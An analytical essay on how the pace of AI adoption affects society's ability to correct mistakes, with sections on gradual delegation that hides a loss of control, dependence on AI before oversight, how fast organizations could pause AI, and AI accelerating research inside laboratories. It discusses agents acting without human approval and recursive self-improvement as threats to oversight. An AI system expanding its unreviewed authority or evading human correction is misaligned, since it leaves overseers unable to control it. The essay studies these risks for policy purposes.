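Competition may still take a long time to remove slow adopters. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* notes that in online groceries, warehouses full of robots operate alongside small sites that rely on human labour. Within a single American manufacturing industry, the heaviest users of robots can have six times the adoption rate of the lightest.

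The same research, which models how automation spreads between firms, also gives a reason to doubt that slow adoption protects workers. When the least advanced firms automate, they become more productive and can pay more, which raises the industry's wage floor and workers' share of income. But when only the leading firms automate, profits rise and workers' share falls. So if AI spreads slowly because most firms lag behind a few leaders, workers could lose economic power even while most workplaces hardly change.

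## When the speed of adoption changes the risk

Arguments about the speed of adoption combine the question of where adoption leads with the question of whether people can correct mistakes on the way. If AI ends up doing nearly all the work that now gives people influence, the final state is much the same whether it takes ten years or forty. But if firms adopt AI quickly, they will have handed over much more work by the time anyone discovers a serious fault.

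### A three-year delay

Suppose that 24.6 percent of American firms use AI, as the BTOS found in early October 2026, and that use then follows a logistic curve until every firm has adopted it. Somebody discovers a serious fault on the first day, and courts, regulators and insurers take three years to respond. By then, the share of firms using AI is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.12 − 3r))

Here r is the yearly rate of adoption, and 1.12 comes from the starting share (ln(0.754 / 0.246)).

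| Rate r | Share using AI after three years | Increase during the delay | Years until 90% of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41% | 16 points | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 35 points | 6.6 |
| 1 | 87% | 62 points | 3.3 |

All three curves end at the same ceiling, so the rate changes only how many firms adopt AI before anyone responds. The rate in the middle row is close to the recent pace in the BTOS.

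The table illustrates timing and does not forecast a loss of control, because firms can use AI without delegating decisions to it. Every firm in the table could still have a person approve whatever AI produces.

The formula multiplies the rate by the length of the delay, so halving the delay limits the increase as much as halving the rate. Institutions that respond within 18 months at a rate of 1 face the same 35-point increase as institutions that take three years at a rate of 0.5. A government that cannot slow adoption could get the same benefit by responding sooner.

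### Time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor favour slow adoption partly because it gives people time to learn from failures. The table supports them, but only because it assumes a fixed three-year delay. Institutions may instead respond once a problem becomes common enough, however long that takes. If regulators act only once half of all firms use AI, they act after about 4.5 years at a rate of 0.25 and after 1.1 years at a rate of 1. The same number of firms are exposed to the fault in both cases, so slower adoption helps only if somebody uses the extra years to prepare.

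The history of other technologies could show whether slow adoption limits the damage from failures. Researchers could list past failures of automated systems and record when someone first documented each one, when a new rule or design followed, and how much use had grown in between. Slow adoption does limit the damage if institutions took about as long to respond to slow-spreading technologies as to fast ones, but not if they took longer whenever a technology spread more slowly.

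Companies' habits give some reason to doubt that they will correct faults quickly. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, which IBM and Oxford Economics carried out between April and June 2026. Only 29 percent said their organizations quickly adjusted decisions and resources when performance measures pointed to a possible improvement. Another 40 percent said people discussed the decision but acted late. This is only indirect evidence about correcting faults, because firms may move faster when something has gone wrong than when they could merely do better.

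### A change too gradual to notice

Slow adoption could also hide a loss of control because no single step alarms anyone. Suppose Calder Fittings had raised the share of orders its agent placed without approval by nine percentage points a year, and its auditor objected only when the share rose by more than ten points in a year. After ten years the agent would be placing 90 percent of orders without approval, and the auditor would never have objected. If Calder had made the whole change in one month, the auditor would have objected at the next visit.

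An auditor who compared each year with the starting point would have objected in the second year, when the share reached 18 percent. The danger therefore depends on the baseline people use as well as on speed, and keeping a fixed baseline is much easier than slowing AI adoption.

Researchers could test this claim by comparing firms that now delegate the same share of some type of decision, such as refunds, to AI, but that reached that share at different speeds, some over several years and others within months. They would ask staff to estimate the share and say whether they accept it. If staff at the slower firms underestimate it more and object less, gradual change hides the loss. If they object just as much, or more because they have seen more failures, it does not. Few firms could take part today, because most do not count their unreviewed decisions.

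Nearly 14 percent of BTOS respondents in the autumn of 2026 did not know whether their firm used AI at all. This suggests that managers may lose track of gradual changes, but the evidence is weak because the Census Bureau had just changed the term for AI in its question.

### A stored-up jump

If AI's abilities grow much faster than firms' use of it, slow adoption can lead to a sudden jump later. Suppose AI could reliably do 30 percent of a firm's tasks today and 60 percent in three years, but the firm delegates only 5 percent because nobody has connected the software to its records. If a supplier solves that problem today, the firm can jump to 30 percent and delegate the rest gradually as the models improve. If the solution takes three years to arrive, the firm can jump straight to 60 percent. Many other firms could do so in the same month, which would leave regulators with little experience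 to draw on.

The evidence on such jumps is mixed. Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models and of ChatGPT Enterprise rose suddenly, which suggests that one change to a product can raise use at many customers at once. But Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly, which suggests that trust builds slowly. All three cases concern how people use a product at their desks, so none shows how quickly firms let AI make decisions without approval.

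If unreviewed decisions rose sharply at many unrelated firms soon after one product change, that would be strong evidence for a stored-up jump. The idea would look much weaker if each firm still needed months of its own work before it could run an agent unsupervised, however capable the model, because firms would then be ready at different times.

This possibility complicates the case for slow adoption. A government that discourages firms from using AI but lets development continue at full speed widens the gap.

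### Dependence before oversight

Fast adoption carries a different danger because firms come to depend on AI before they have decided who oversees it. In IBM's survey, 48 percent of executives said AI agents could start and complete tasks spanning several workflows. While 73 percent said their organizations had identified the decisions that need human oversight, only 61 percent said the rules on who may decide what were clear and consistently applied.

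That leaves 39 percent without clear rules, but these may not be the organizations with agents. Anywhere from zero to 39 percent of respondents could have agents but no clear rules. If having agents were unrelated to having clear rules, the share would be about 19 percent (0.48 × 0.39). IBM could settle this by publishing the actual share.

The same survey contains evidence against the claim. Three quarters of the executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, so most of these organizations have some oversight that sometimes slows them down. However, people whose job is to introduce AI may describe even a brief check as a delay. IBM sells software and advice for managing AI, which gives it a reason to draw attention to gaps in companies' controls.

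Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to restrain AI use somewhat, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. *Lab vs. Life* replies that AI may make fewer mistakes in the future, which would weaken this restraint just as firms had grown used to relying on it. The review therefore recommends watching how closely people supervise AI.

Researchers could test whether fast adoption creates the danger with three dates for each agent: when it first acted without approval, when the firm assigned someone to review it, and when the firm let go of the people who used to do the work. If firms that adopt quickly tend to cut staff before they set up reviews, and slower firms do not, fast adoption is the cause. If slow adopters are just as likely never to set up a review, the problem is poor management at any speed.

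### How quickly organizations could stop

All these dangers are smaller if organizations can take work back from AI, but there is little evidence on how quickly they could do so. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* reports that most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its cost exceeded approved limits.

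Calder's agent places 900 orders a month without approval. If pausing it took five business days, about 214 more orders would go through, costing roughly $43,000 at an average of $200 each. Calder could survive that, but the same delay would be far more serious at a company whose agent moved money for thousands of customers.

Deloitte asked finance chiefs about excessive costs, which are not an emergency. A firm that needs days to agree on a spending freeze might still be able to disconnect a dangerous agent within minutes. Organizations could also take longer to act than their finance chiefs think, since probably few have tried. Deloitte too benefits when a survey finds weak controls, because it advises companies on managing technology.

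Another obstacle to abandoning an AI system is that the person who first sees a reason to do so will often need other people's agreement. Only 18 percent of the AI executives in IBM's survey had full control over decisions about AI investment.

Someone also has to do an AI agent's work while it is paused. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to place an order, Calder's 900 orders a month take 300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. If the clerks have left, Calder may have to turn the agent back on before anyone has fixed it.

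The Republican chairs of two US House committees have made a much stronger claim about how hard it is to remove AI. In a November report, they warn that removing Chinese AI models from American companies would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The models are "open-weight", which means that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The chairs list Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users.

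The chairs consider these models a security risk, and a long removal time strengthens their case for acting soon. They had been investigating consumer apps, business software and systems with access to sensitive data since April, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The estimated removal time is plausible for a company that has adapted a model and built it into many products, but less so for one that uses a model through an ordinary subscription, since about 4 percent of Ramp's customers cancel with a given AI supplier every month.

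Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would not reduce a company's dependence on AI either. The chairs' estimate covers the difficulty of changing suppliers and Deloitte's figure covers the time needed to pause, but neither shows how long an organization would need to put people back in charge of a task. The best evidence would come from drills in which a company switched an agent off for a day, did the work by hand and recorded what went wrong.

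### A few organizations can matter most

National averages can be a poor guide to any of these dangers because control may depend on a few organizations. Suppose three of a country's 20,000 firms process nearly all card payments. If those three let AI block payments without review, the share of firms that delegate decisions rises by only 0.015 percentage points, but a single fault could stop most purchases in the country. The share would rise by 25 points if 5,000 restaurants let AI reorder their napkins, which would put hardly anyone at risk.

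A count of firms also leaves out the faults they share. If a thousand firms use the same model, one bad update could make them all fail on the same day, which is unlikely if each uses a different system.

The companies that develop AI are a special case. They are a tiny fraction of firms, but their employees shape the models that many other firms use. These companies also use new models internally before customers can buy them, so a survey of ordinary businesses cannot detect the earliest changes.

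### AI use inside AI laboratories

The most detailed outside examination of an AI laboratory was METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

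METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on how METR analyses a combined index of benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
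| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

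METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

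Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The published benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research, and people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

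The Google figures show that an organization can use AI for far more work than it delegates to AI. AI writes most of the code, but it makes about 12 percent of changes without a person's help, and someone may still have approved those before they took effect.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This gives a different impression from the October report, but the interview may have covered newer models. He may also have meant that AI helps with many steps, which could be true without a measurable overall gain if other steps, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, limit the speed of the work.

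Anthropic and Google could both be right about their own laboratories. METR's evidence deserves somewhat more weight than Google's because METR is independent and saw internal data, but the redactions reduce that advantage. Both companies also stand to gain from their claims. Rapid progress appeals to Anthropic's investors and supports its call for a speed limit, while Google benefits if regulators believe its staff are still in charge. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading laboratory, though by an uncertain amount.

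If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice its earlier rate, institutions that took three years to respond would face six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Even a laboratory watching for this kind of change may be slow to recognize it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic did not announce that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress until November 10, in an amended securities filing, and it based that announcement on what it expected from future models. If METR is right about July and both statements refer to the same threshold, the company took almost four months to acknowledge crossing it.

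### Proposals to set the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development.

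The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It will also delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

Two attempts to model the waiting period suggest that it would delay AI progress by months at most. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later AI would be able to automate different kinds of work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

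| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers would continue their work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by just two or three days. The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence because both use a forecasting model from Lifland's own organization, the AI Futures Project, and that model's forecasts have wide margins of error. Still, both estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

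Critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over the six further generations of models he imagines, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, with a gradual restart only if China refuses. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

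The waiting period would restrict only how AI developers use a new model in their own development work, so it would hardly affect adoption elsewhere. Calder could start using the model on the day it went on sale, and let it place orders without approval, while the developer's researchers were still waiting to use it to help develop its successor. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. That would delay the adoption of those models, but firms could still delegate more to the ones they already have.

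Slower development could still make adoption safer, because the gap between what AI can do and what firms let it do would grow more slowly. It would not require firms to keep their clerks or to decide who reviews an agent's work. Adoption would continue even if development stopped completely, since three quarters of American firms had yet to report using AI in the autumn of 2026.

Some proposals do govern adoption. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their rule depends on where a model comes from, so a company could let an American model make every decision and still comply. A rule meant to keep people in control would depend on what the organization delegates. It could require payment processors, hospitals and power companies to count decisions that take effect without review, compare the count with a fixed starting point,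 and prove each year that their staff can do the work with the AI switched off. A wholesaler like Calder would not need such a rule, because its customers can buy pipe fittings elsewhere.
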